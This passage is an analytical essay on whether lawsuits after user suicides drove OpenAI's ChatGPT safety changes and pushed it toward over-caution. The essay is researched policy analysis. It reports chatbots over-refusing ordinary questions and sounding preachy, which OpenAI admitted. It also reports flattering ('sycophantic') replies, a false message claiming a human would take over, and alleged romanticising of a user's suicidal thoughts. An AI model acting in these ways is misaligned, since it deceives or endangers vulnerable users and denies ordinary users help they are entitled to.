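*OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* (Ekpotu, 2026) describes a feature that would give adults who opted in franker conversations about medicine and relationships, darker fiction and fewer disclaimers, as well as the erotica that got most of the attention. Many adults with no interest in erotica could have used the other options.

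OpenAI missed the December date, reportedly because Altman had moved staff to higher priorities, such as the model's intelligence and personality, in a "code red" memo. The delay also gave engineers more time to work on age checks. That month Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, said she expected the feature in the first quarter of 2026, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. In March the company postponed it again. A spokesperson told Axios that OpenAI still believed in "treating adults like adults", but was concentrating on improvements for more users and needed more time to get the experience right.

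Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. The company's explanation was that it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The press reported several other reasons, which The Next Web summarises:

- Advisers warned that users could form unhealthy attachments. One said that ChatGPT might become a "sexy suicide coach".
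- Some staff doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission.
- Some investors saw little profit in it and a risk to the company's reputation.
- When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.
- The age checks made too many mistakes.

These reasons are compatible with the ones OpenAI gave. A company worried about attachment has reason to study it, and if it expects little revenue, it loses little money by waiting. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason mattered most.

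The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI is not known to have released the feature since.

### Does sorting users by age reduce over-caution?

Sorting users by age could let ChatGPT be less cautious with adults, if the sorting were accurate. A single set of rules has to be safe enough for a 13-year-old, which makes it too cautious for most adults. With separate rules for minors, ChatGPT could refuse a teenager's request for violent roleplay and still help an adult novelist with a fight scene.

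However, each mistake in sorting users by age matters more when the two versions differ more. A 14-year-old who passes as an adult today gets the ordinary ChatGPT, which still has its general safeguards. With adult mode, the same mistake could have given them access to explicit sexual conversations. This may be why OpenAI went ahead with the teen version despite an error rate that counted against adult mode. So far, adults have been inconvenienced by age sorting but have not received the promised access to erotica.

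Elgan (2026) makes the opposite objection in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, arguing that the teen version proves OpenAI knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful and chooses not to do it for adults. He has a point about some of the rules, since few adults would lose much if ChatGPT stopped implying that it has feelings for them. But other teen restrictions, such as the limits on violent fiction, would be too cautious if OpenAI applied them to everyone.

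Age is also only a rough guide to who is vulnerable. Most 17-year-olds can safely discuss a sad novel. Zane Shamblin was 23 when he died, and the man in the First County Bank case was 56, so a perfect age check would have given both of them the adult version.

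## Did the lawsuits cause the changes?

OpenAI launched safety routing, parental controls and age prediction in the five months after Adam Raine's parents sued it in August 2025. The suit almost certainly affected the timing of the company's announcements, and it probably influenced some of the measures for teenagers. It is less likely to have started the work on detecting distress, because OpenAI had begun some of that work before the suit and regulators were pressing the company in the same weeks.

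### What OpenAI did in the weeks after the suit

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published its post on ChatGPT's safeguards. The company said it "had planned to share more after our next major update", but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to share more now. The post did not mention the suit, and other deaths were in the news, but it clearly served as part of OpenAI's reply. CBS News' *OpenAI says changes will be made to ChatGPT* quotes the company's response to the Raines, in which the sentences on parental controls and emergency contacts match the post word for word.

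OpenAI also wrote that it was working on an update to GPT-5 that would handle delusional users better, which sounds like the update of 3 October. If OpenAI had meant to wait for that update before making the announcement, the suit brought the announcement forward by about five weeks. It is harder to tell whether the suit also brought the work forward.

On 2 September OpenAI gave itself 120 days, until the end of the year, to launch as many improvements as possible. It released parental controls within a month, as promised, but Trusted Contact, which grew out of another part of the plan, took until May 2026. Raine (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, told senators that OpenAI had been willing to rush safety testing in a week but now wanted months to protect children. He also said that on the day the family sued, OpenAI "was forced to admit" that its systems were flawed.

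On 16 September, three weeks after saying that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, OpenAI changed its policy for teenagers. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm. The Raines had asked for reports to parents when they sued. Altman also said that OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide with teenagers, even in creative writing, although adults could still get help with a story that depicts a suicide.

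Work already under way doesn't easily explain such a quick change of policy. However, Altman published the post just before a Senate hearing on chatbots, so the suit is not the only possible cause. In a companion post that day, OpenAI credited two weeks of conversations with "experts, advocacy groups and policymakers". It also added quiet hours to the planned parental controls, only 13 days before they launched.

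### What was already under way

Three weeks before the suit, OpenAI had published similar but less detailed plans in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025). The company admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It said it was developing tools to detect distress and point people to help, and it switched on break reminders that day. More than 90 physicians had helped write criteria for judging long conversations, and OpenAI was setting up an advisory group on mental health and youth development.

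GPT-5 came out later that week. OpenAI estimated that it gave poor replies in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. OpenAI must have done the training behind this improvement before the Raines sued.

In the *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that OpenAI failed even to acknowledge the safety problems until they sued, but OpenAI had already acknowledged some of them in a post on 4 August. That post contains nothing about suicide, parental controls, age checks or contacting a user's family. It shows that OpenAI was already trying to handle distress better, but not that it had planned most of its later measures for teenagers.

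The only evidence outsiders have of when work on the parental controls began is OpenAI's later statement that it started building tools for families "earlier this year". That is plausible, because five weeks would be very little time to build account linking and alerts and train reviewers. The Raines call the launch hasty and cite a Washington Post reporter who got past the controls within minutes. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI started early and then released the controls sooner than it intended.

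An earlier lawsuit may also have influenced work that began before the Raines sued. OpenAI's lawyers would have had good reason to follow Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, especially after the May 2025 ruling. The August post therefore can't show what the company would have done if nobody had sued a chatbot developer.

### Why a defendant would deny the connection

In February 2026 OpenAI listed its principles for handling the mental health cases, including that it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". This is weak evidence about why the company acted in 2025, because it is a promise about the future and OpenAI would have reason to say it whether or not it was true.

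If OpenAI said a lawsuit had made it add a safeguard, plaintiffs could argue that the safeguard had been feasible all along. California's Evidence Code generally stops plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that this rule doesn't apply to strict product liability, which is one of the Raines' claims. An admission could also encourage other families to sue.

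But denying that the lawsuits caused the changes is also risky for OpenAI. If it was building family tools and distress detection in early 2025, it may have recognised the need for them while Adam Raine was still alive. "Earlier this year" could mean before or after his death in April.

The plaintiffs also have mixed motives. They want credit for forcing OpenAI to act, but they want a court to order more, so they have to argue that the changes are inadequate. The Raines dismiss the changes as public relations.

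### The Raines' demands and OpenAI's changes

If the suit shaped OpenAI's choices, the new measures should resemble what the family asked for. These demands come from the amended complaint, except the last, which Matthew Raine made in the Senate.

| What the Raines asked for | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Age verification for every user | Age prediction from January 2026, with identity checks mainly for adults it takes for minors | Partly adopted |
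| Parental consent and parental controls | Optional controls from September 2025, with no check on consent | Partly adopted |
| Reports to parents about suicidal thoughts | Alerts after human review, for linked accounts only | Partly adopted |
| Refusals about methods that nobody can get around | Trained refusals, which predate the suit and can still fail | Partly adopted |
| No marketing to minors without safety disclosures | A resource page for parents, and later a version of ChatGPT for teenagers | Partly adopted |
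| Automatic end to conversations about methods | Kept the instruction never to quit such conversations | Not adopted |
| Prominent warnings about dependency | Break reminders, which predate the suit | Not adopted |
| Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | None known | Not adopted |
| Deletion of models and data built from minors' chats | None known | Not adopted |
| Withdrawal of GPT-4o unless OpenAI could guarantee that ChatGPT was safe | Removed GPT-4o in February 2026 | Adopted five months later |

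The one change OpenAI adopted in full, removing GPT-4o, may have been unrelated to the lawsuits. OpenAI removed GPT-5 Instant at the same time, so it may have just been replacing old models.

Most of the partial matches are also weak evidence, because almost anyone worried about teenagers would have suggested age checks and parental controls. Character.AI already had similar controls, as Axios pointed out that September. Axios' *OpenAI is building a ChatGPT for teens* (2025) adds that technology companies have made special versions for young people for years, "usually in response to lawsuits". That history makes it more plausible that the Raines' suit mattered, but also shows that OpenAI didn't need the suit to get the idea.

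The demands more specific to the family are a better test, and OpenAI did not adopt most of them. It disagreed with the Raines about ending conversations. The family also demanded audits, which would have given an outsider some control, and the deletion of models, which would have been very expensive. Meetali Jain, one of the family's original lawyers, told CBS News that an independent party must hold AI companies to their promises. No outside monitor is known to have that role at OpenAI.

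The reports to parents are the best evidence that the suit influenced OpenAI. The demand was specific, and OpenAI changed its stated policy within three weeks. But the finished feature is narrower than the one Altman described, because OpenAI can alert only parents who have linked their accounts.

### Pressure from officials and the press

The suit was one of several pressures on OpenAI in the second half of 2025:

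| Date in 2025 | Pressure | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| August | Press reports on deaths linked to ChatGPT | Nothing |
| 25 August | Letter from 44 attorneys general to 13 companies | Guardrails against sexualising children |
| 5 September | Letter to OpenAI from the attorneys general of California and Delaware | Better safety measures, with no list of features |
| 11 September | Federal Trade Commission orders to seven companies | Information about testing, age limits and harm to minors |
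| 16–18 September | Senate hearing, then a senator's letters to five companies | Communications about chatbot policies |
| 13 October | California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, signed | A protocol for suicidal users and reminders for minors, from January 2026 |
| 27–28 October | Terms for OpenAI's restructuring | Continued work on risks to teenagers, and a safety committee able to halt releases |
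| 10 December | Letter from 42 attorneys general to 13 companies | Safety testing, recall procedures and warnings, with commitments by 16 January |

Some of this pressure did not depend on the Raines. In August, before the Raines sued, a mother wrote in the New York Times that her 29-year-old daughter had asked ChatGPT to help write a suicide note, according to Axios. The 44 attorneys general wrote the day before the suit. They were reacting mainly to internal Meta documents that allowed the company's assistants to engage in romantic roleplay with children, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025).

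California and Delaware probably had the most leverage over OpenAI. The company was seeking approval from both states' attorneys general to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider its mission as well as its shareholders. Losing the restructuring was a much bigger threat to OpenAI than one family's claim for damages. The attorneys general met OpenAI's lawyers in early September and then wrote to the company that "whatever safeguards were in place did not work", according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*.

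Later that month, after talking to Altman about the suit, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by what the company had done since, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI promised to "continue" reducing risks to teenagers, but the agreement names no specific safeguard. It lets Bonta's office meet senior staff every quarter, which is the closest thing to the regular audits the Raines wanted. Delaware's terms require directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety questions, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

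Matching dates can also be misleading. The California agreement is dated 27 October, the day OpenAI published the results of its retraining with clinicians. That retraining had taken months, so the agreement could have affected only the timing of the announcement. Similarly, the Raines' suit may not have caused the changes OpenAI announced on the same day.

Fortune (2025) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection regulator, sent its orders on 11 September. The FTC issued them under a power to conduct studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose (FTC, 2025). It asked how companies test chatbots before and after release, reduce harm to children and enforce their age rules, so a company preparing to answer would want to have such measures to report.

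Five days later, OpenAI announced age prediction hours before the Senate hearing, according to Axios. Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) sets out the document demands that followed. Vaishnavi J, a youth-safety consultant, noted in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025) that by the end of the month OpenAI had published three posts about teenagers in two weeks.

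California's legislature was also close to passing SB 243, which would let people sue over harm from companion chatbots. Technology groups preferred it to the more sweeping AB 1064, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis (2025). The final law requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. OpenAI could dispute whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot, but it had good reason to prepare for the law.

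The December letter came too late to explain most of the changes. OpenAI published its Under-18 Principles eight days later, and outside psychologists had already reviewed a draft of its guidance on teenagers. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction four days after the deadline set by the attorneys general, but had announced the system in September.

Part of this official pressure was probably an indirect effect of the lawsuits. California and Delaware cited Adam Raine's death. The witnesses at the Senate hearing included his father, Garcia and a Texas mother who had also sued Character.AI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists deaths that match those in the Garcia, Raine and First County Bank cases. The deaths would have drawn some attention without the lawsuits, but the Raines' complaint gave officials long quotations from their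 son's conversations.

### Developers that families had not sued

If lawsuits were the main cause, developers that families had not sued should have changed their assistants less. Comparing them with developers that were sued is an imperfect test, because there are few large developers and all of them could read about the Raines' case.

Google is a poor comparison because it has been sued too. Garcia named it as a defendant in October 2024, and a second family that testified in the Senate had also sued it, according to CADE's *Parents tell congress AI chatbots put children at risk*. In March 2026, a family sued Google over a death they linked to its own chatbot, Gemini. Google disputes the claim.

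Meta is a more useful comparison because, although it was under legal pressure over other harms, no family is known to have sued it over a chatbot-related suicide by September 2025. Yet by 5 September it had introduced controls meant to stop its chatbots from discussing suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with teenagers and to direct them to expert help, WHYY reports. That was closer to the refusal rule the Raines wanted than anything ChatGPT then had. The leaked documents and the letter from the attorneys general are the obvious explanation, though the Raines' suit may have added to the pressure. In January 2026, shortly before New Mexico's case against it went to trial, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

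Anthropic is the clearest comparison because it received no FTC order and no family is known to have sued it over a user's death in 2025, although it did receive both multistate letters. It offers its chatbot, Claude, only to adults, so it had less need for parental controls. In December 2025 it described a detector that shows users a banner with crisis resources when a conversation suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm.

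Transluce found that newer models handle obvious crises better. This supports the same conclusion, because its tests also covered models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Crisis responses would therefore probably have improved without a suit against each developer. But companies also take warning from suits against their rivals, so the comparison may understate the effect of litigation.

### How much credit the suits deserve

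The Raines' suit mostly explains the timing of OpenAI's August announcement and partly explains the reports to parents. The suit and the officials who took up the family's case may also have hastened the parental controls and age prediction. The suit explains little of the first work on distress detection, but it may partly explain how quickly OpenAI finished the October retraining.

OpenAI might not have kept becoming more cautious without the suit. Earlier in August, it had changed GPT-5 after users complained that the model seemed "emotionless". *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the company as "vacillating" on safety. The suit gave OpenAI a reason not to give in completely to users who wanted a warmer chatbot.

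OpenAI's internal documents could give a firmer answer. Product plans from before 26 August would show which features the company had already scheduled, and messages from the following three weeks might show why it decided to contact parents.

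## Which way does legal exposure push?

The Raines' suit probably sped up some of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers, and many more suits have followed. This legal exposure could make chatbots worse for everyone else, because a company that fears blame for a death may have its assistant refuse or redirect people who were never in danger.

That worry is probably justified for some subjects, especially medication. But most of the suits are over flattery and emotional dependence, which refusals don't fix. Evidence from medicine, the closest precedent that has been measured, also suggests that fear of lawsuits has a modest effect.

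### Why liability could cause over-caution

A company's legal costs come almost entirely from the crises its chatbot misses. If ChatGPT misses a crisis and the user dies, the family may sue. A student who only wanted help with chemistry and got a crisis line number has lost a few minutes and has no reason to sue.

A simple formula shows how this could affect a detector that decides whether to divert a message, which here means giving a crisis response in place of ordinary help. Suppose the message has a probability p of coming from someone in crisis, a needless diversion costs C and a missed crisis costs H. Diverting the message wastes C if there is no crisis, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Answering normally has an expected cost of p × H. Diverting is cheaper when p × H exceeds (1 − p) × C, or in other words when:

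p > C / (C + H)

With illustrative values of C = 1 and H = 1,000, the company should divert any message with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a crisis. If lawsuits raise H to 10,000, the threshold falls to about 0.01%. Suppose the detector estimates a 0.05% chance that the chemistry student is in crisis. The student gets help with chemistry at the first threshold and a crisis response at the second. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of all messages show signs of suicidal thoughts. If all of those counted as crises, a detector using the second threshold would divert every message unless it found evidence that the message was harmless.

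A death is far worse than an annoyance, so a lower threshold may be appropriate. It is too low only if the company bears a larger share of the harm from missed crises than of the harm from needless diversions. The invented figures below assume that a needless diversion causes 1 unit of harm in total and a missed crisis causes 1,000, and that a company nobody can sue bears a fifth of the harm from needless diversions and a twentieth of the harm from missed crises.

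| Whose costs count | C | H | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| A company nobody can sue | 0.2 | 50 | 0.4% |
| A company that pays for every missed crisis | 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.02% |
| The same company, if needless diversions also drive users away | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

In this example, the company sets its threshold four times too high if nobody can sue it and five times too low if it is fully liable. Some liability would therefore be an improvement. Users can also correct a threshold that is too low by leaving, because each lost customer raises C.

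The formula also assumes that a crisis response works. If it prevented only one in ten of the deaths, an H of 10,000 would justify no more caution than an H of 1,000 with a fully effective response. But a crisis response can help the company in court even if it did nothing for the user. OpenAI's defence against the Raines already relies on more than 100 referrals in their son's chats. So a company could decide to add helpline numbers mainly to have evidence for its defence, which is perhaps the most likely way for lawsuits to cause over-caution.

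Engineers can also reduce both errors at once by building a better detector. The hypothetical detector described earlier wrongly flagged about 10,000 people in a million. If engineers cut that to 1,000 and the detector still caught the same share of crises, about 9,000 fewer people per million would get a needless crisis response. Lawsuits make such a detector more valuable, so companies should put some effort into improving accuracy as well as lowering thresholds.

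### What the plaintiffs want to change

The Shamblins' suit would push OpenAI in several directions. The family wants more refusals and faults ChatGPT for staying engaged with a suicidal user. According to McGuireWoods, the Shamblins also allege that ChatGPT romanticised their son's suicidal thoughts during a four-hour conversation before he died, and that it displayed a message about handing him over to a human when no human was there. OpenAI could fix the handover problem by connecting users to a real person or by removing the message.

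The Shamblins' unfair competition claim could make ChatGPT colder. They argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising psychotherapy without a licence by using clinical empathy and open-ended questions. A cautious lawyer might conclude that the assistant should sound less sympathetic and ask fewer questions. Counting refusals would not detect this kind of over-caution.

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) calls the phrase "sycophantic design" in the coordinated California cases "a specific architectural critique" of systems built to please their users. To answer that criticism, OpenAI would have to change how it trains and rewards its models. More refusals would not be enough, because a chatbot could refuse every question about self-harm and still agree with a user who believes the neighbours are spying on them.

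Refusals also do little about dependence. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes users of the companion app Replika who felt guilty about abandoning a chatbot. The paper attributes this partly to the relationship having no natural end, and suggests that developers' commercial interest in keeping people engaged may contribute. Most of its causal claims are untested hypotheses, but if they are right, the remedy is to design companions that users can leave easily. Sudden refusals could even hurt people who are already attached, since the paper also lists vulnerability to a product's withdrawal as a harmful trait.

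Medical advice is the clearest exception. The parents of the woman with epilepsy blame her death on a medication schedule that ChatGPT wrote. If it had refused to write the schedule, they would have had no claim over it. A company can easily block this kind of request, and a jury would have little trouble understanding why it should have. But many people ask about medication for good reasons, and some of them can't quickly reach a doctor. Most of the harm from a broad refusal rule would fall on them.

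### How likely a company is to lose

The legal part of H depends on what a company expects to pay, which may be much less than the harm. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.5 million people a week if it has a billion weekly users. Families have filed very few suits by comparison, and they still have to prove that ChatGPT's replies caused the harm.

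Families have mostly lost similar suits over songs and games. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne. The court held that the First Amendment protected the music and that the musician and record companies could not have foreseen the death. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), which followed a school shooting in Kentucky, a federal appeals court rejected claims against makers of video games and a film, again because the makers could not have foreseen the shooting.

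Those cases may be poor guides to the chatbot suits. A record company sells the same song to everyone and knows nothing about the person listening. ChatGPT writes each reply for one user, often after that user has described their state of mind, and OpenAI's software may already have flagged the conversation. That makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

Social media companies have had mixed results in court. A California jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child, and it awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). But a California appeals court has refused to revive negligence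 and nuisance claims that four school districts brought over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. An injured user may therefore have a much better chance of winning than an institution that paid for the consequences.

OpenAI could easily pay $6 million. It has more reason to worry about punitive damages, trial publicity and a long series of similar verdicts. A company will be more cautious if it plans for its worst year than if it plans for the average cost of a missed crisis.

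### When a safer design makes things worse

California's rules on defective design allow the argument that too much caution does harm. The state's two tests for a defective design come from the Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). In that case, a construction worker jumped from a high-lift loader and was hit by falling lumber. He argued that the loader should have had a seat belt and a roll bar, which would have let him stay in the cab. The maker's experts replied that a seat belt would have made the machine more dangerous by keeping the operator from getting out quickly.

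Under the risk-benefit test, a jury can weigh arguments of this kind. It considers how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and its "adverse consequences to the product and to the consumer." The court gave the example of moving a fuel tank, which might prevent one accident but create a greater risk in other, more common ones. OpenAI could similarly argue that a chatbot that ends conversations about suicide might have protected one user but would leave many others alone at a bad moment.

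The court also required the maker to prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury. OpenAI would therefore need evidence that staying in the conversation helps people and that refusals do harm. This gives a company a legal reason to measure over-caution, which it might otherwise ignore. It also weakens the defence that nobody understands exactly why a language model produces the words it does, because unclear facts usually hurt the side with the burden of proof.

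Under this test, juries can also hear about the product's safety record and the cost of alternatives. The wider evidence means more expert witnesses and a longer, more expensive trial, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions*.

The consumer-expectation test is less favourable to OpenAI because the benefits of a design are no defence under it. The Supreme Court of California later limited the test, in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), to cases in which jurors can judge from everyday experience how safe the product should be. Most people would probably expect a chatbot not to encourage suicide, but few could say from experience how a language model should respond to an ambiguous remark in the third hour of a conversation. OpenAI will presumably argue that jurors need experts to answer that question and that the risk-benefit test should therefore apply.

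Careful testing would only partly protect the company. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* advises developers to keep records of thorough, repeated safety tests, which should help against negligence claims. But under *Barker*, even a maker that took reasonable precautions can be strictly liable if the jury concludes "upon hindsight" that the design was unsafe. Test records can also hurt a company that found a problem and launched anyway. The safest course is to test and then act on the results, which might mean retraining the model, improving the detector or simply making the model refuse more often.

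### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Two federal defences could remove most of this exposure. One is Section 230, but it covers only what other people post, and ChatGPT writes its own replies. National Law Review expects AI companies to try this defence but calls it "highly unlikely" to succeed. Section 230 still works well for companies that distribute other people's material. A federal judge in California used it to dismiss a claim that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe when it was full of scam apps, though the plaintiffs may amend their complaint (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). The states suing OpenAI also complain about false promises of safety, but they blame material that OpenAI's own model wrote.

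The First Amendment question is more open, since the judge in Garcia's case declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's words are speech, but could still do so later. Another federal judge has told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. A chatbot's sentences look more like speech than a ranking of videos does, so that ruling may not apply to chatbots.

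These defences could affect what companies change as well as how much they pay. If courts protected a chatbot's words but not the design of the app around them, plaintiffs would focus on age checks, memory, break reminders and the lack of human help, and companies would have more reason to change these than to make the model refuse. If courts allowed claims over individual replies, companies would have a stronger reason to block risky subjects altogether.

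### Whether a later fix counts against the company

Companies might also hesitate to fix a chatbot if plaintiffs could use the fix against them. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code prevents this only when plaintiffs offer the fix to prove "negligence or culpable conduct" (FindLaw, *California Code, Evidence Code*).

The exception for strict liability comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974). A passenger who was seriously injured when a vehicle plunged into a canyon blamed its aluminium gearbox. Three years after the accident, the maker switched to iron. The court held that the jury could hear about the change and upheld a $700,000 verdict. It reasoned that a mass producer would not leave a product dangerous, and risk countless more lawsuits, just to keep one improvement out of evidence.

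OpenAI's behaviour so far fits that reasoning, since it has kept adding safeguards while the suits continue. But the dissenting judge in *Ault* wrote that car makers change hundreds of things in each new model for reasons unrelated to safety, and that jurors who hear about one change may treat it as a confession. His point applies even better to chatbots, because OpenAI updates ChatGPT constantly and a lawyer could present almost any update as an admission.

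The rule also depends on where a family sues. Since 1997, federal courts have excluded evidence of later repairs in strict liability cases too, according to vLex's *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases*. A San Francisco jury could therefore hear about the October 2025 retraining as proof of a defect, while a federal jury in Florida generally could not. If OpenAI convinces the California court that ChatGPT is a service, the company would escape strict product liability, and *Ault* would no longer help the plaintiffs.

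### Ending the conversation or staying in it

The Shamblins' proposed design, which ends the conversation when a user turns to self-harm, conflicts with much suicide-prevention practice. The 988 Lifeline advises people helping someone who is suicidal to ask directly, be there, help keep them safe, help them connect with support and follow up. Someone who has just disclosed a suicidal thought might feel rejected if the chat ended.

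Fear of blame seems to make human professionals withdraw as well. *Mental health practitioners' experiences and practices in making decisions about onward care* (Suzuki, Bakou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of staff who see suicidal patients in emergency departments. In three, fear of liability for a suicide led staff to define risk narrowly, document everything and pass responsibility to other services. In another, staff asked yes-or-no questions to get definite answers for the record. Staff in two studies felt that concentrating on risk made them miss chances to help the patient during the assessment. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and from the UK, so it can't show how often this happens. But a chatbot that asks one standard question and gives a phone number would behave in much the same way.

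Psychiatrists who practise defensively can also do too much. *A Narrative Review of Defensive Medical Practice in Psychiatry* (Hassanally, 2022) cites a survey in the north of England in which 21% of respondents reported admitting patients they could have managed in the community. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* also lists coercion and avoiding patients with complex problems as defensive habits. A chatbot company could similarly overreact by alerting families or the police too readily.

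None of this proves that a chatbot should stay in every conversation. The advice to be there for someone who is suicidal is meant for people, who can notice a change in someone's voice, sit with them or drive them to a hospital. ChatGPT's safeguards have been weakest in long conversations, and the Shamblins blame a chatbot that stayed for four hours. The clinicians' open letter that the Raines cite recommends a short reply that sends the user to another person. A chatbot should probably stay long enough to get a human involved, and stop discussing methods or plans in the meantime. A plaintiff would have trouble calling that abandonment, and because OpenAI has already built parts of this design, it could not easily argue that the design is infeasible.

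### What happened when doctors could not be sued

Doctors have faced a similar incentive for decades. They may order an unnecessary test because a patient can sue over a missed illness but will rarely sue over an extra test. Economists call this defensive medicine and have measured it by comparing places where the legal threat differs.

The best evidence that legal exposure has an effect comes from the US military. Active-duty patients can't sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but they can sue if a civilian hospital treats them. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared active-duty patients treated in each setting. To account for other differences between military and civilian hospitals, they also looked at retirees and service members' families, who can sue in either place. As a further check, they studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty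 patients into civilian care.

The study found "suggestive evidence" that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital inpatients by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Diagnostic testing fell by more, about 22%, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), which summarizes an earlier version of the study. Doctors therefore seem to be most defensive when deciding whether something is wrong, and crisis detection involves the same decision.

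Texas, Georgia and South Carolina gave emergency doctors something close to immunity from malpractice suits by requiring patients to prove gross negligence. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared care before and after the change with care in neighbouring states, and found little effect. Scans and hospital admissions did not fall in any of the three states, and charges fell only in Georgia, by 3.6%. The study used 3.8 million patient records, so it would probably have detected a large effect. Waxman suggested that "the path of least resistance" may still favour more care, according to RAND's *Making It More Difficult to Sue Physicians for Malpractice May Not Reduce* (2014).

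Quinn, Chung and Kim (2023), in *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain*, measured paid malpractice claims instead of changes in the law. Emergency departments admitted about 17% of low-risk chest pain patients on average, and that share was 3.7 percentage points higher when a state had one more paid claim per 100,000 people. Admissions for heart attacks, where doctors have little choice, did not change. Defensive medicine would produce this pattern, but one extra claim is a big increase on an average of 2.5, and something else could have changed in those states at the same time. Low-risk admissions also fell over the decade as doctors got better tools for judging risk, and the researchers think such tools probably matter more than changes in malpractice law.

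The studies suggest that the threat of lawsuits makes doctors somewhat more cautious, mainly in uncertain cases, and that they may stay cautious after the threat recedes. A chatbot company could respond quite differently. Hospitals can usually charge for an unnecessary scan, which also gives the patient more care. OpenAI earns nothing from a refusal and may lose a subscriber, and the user gets less help. These differences should make chatbots less defensive than doctors. But a worried executive at OpenAI could make ChatGPT more cautious with a billion people overnight by lowering one threshold, whereas doctors decide for one patient at a time and often differ from colleagues under the same law.

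## Has ChatGPT become too cautious?

ChatGPT probably became too cautious for many ordinary users in late 2025 and early 2026. The best evidence is that OpenAI has admitted it twice. But nobody has measured how much more cautious ChatGPT became, and in recent tests it still gave unsafe answers to some of the people the caution was meant to protect.

### What OpenAI has admitted

Sam Altman first acknowledged on 14 October 2025 that ChatGPT's restrictions had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He wrote that OpenAI had made it "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health, and did not give the lawsuits as a reason. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* quotes the post, which also promised erotica for verified adults.

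Chief executives rarely invent faults in their own products, so he was probably right that many people were getting a worse ChatGPT. But he gave no figures, and the admission was easier to make because he was also announcing a fix. His stated reason is harder to assess, because OpenAI was a defendant and had good reason not to mention the lawsuits. The stated motive also overlaps with the legal one, since the Raines were suing over how ChatGPT had treated a suicidal teenager.

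OpenAI was more specific in March 2026, when it replaced GPT-5.2 Instant, then ChatGPT's most-used model. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the company acknowledged feedback that the old model sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, or sounded "overly cautious or preachy", particularly on sensitive topics. Altman had promised five months earlier to relax most of the restrictions, so either OpenAI had not kept the promise or GPT-5.2 Instant had undone some of the progress.

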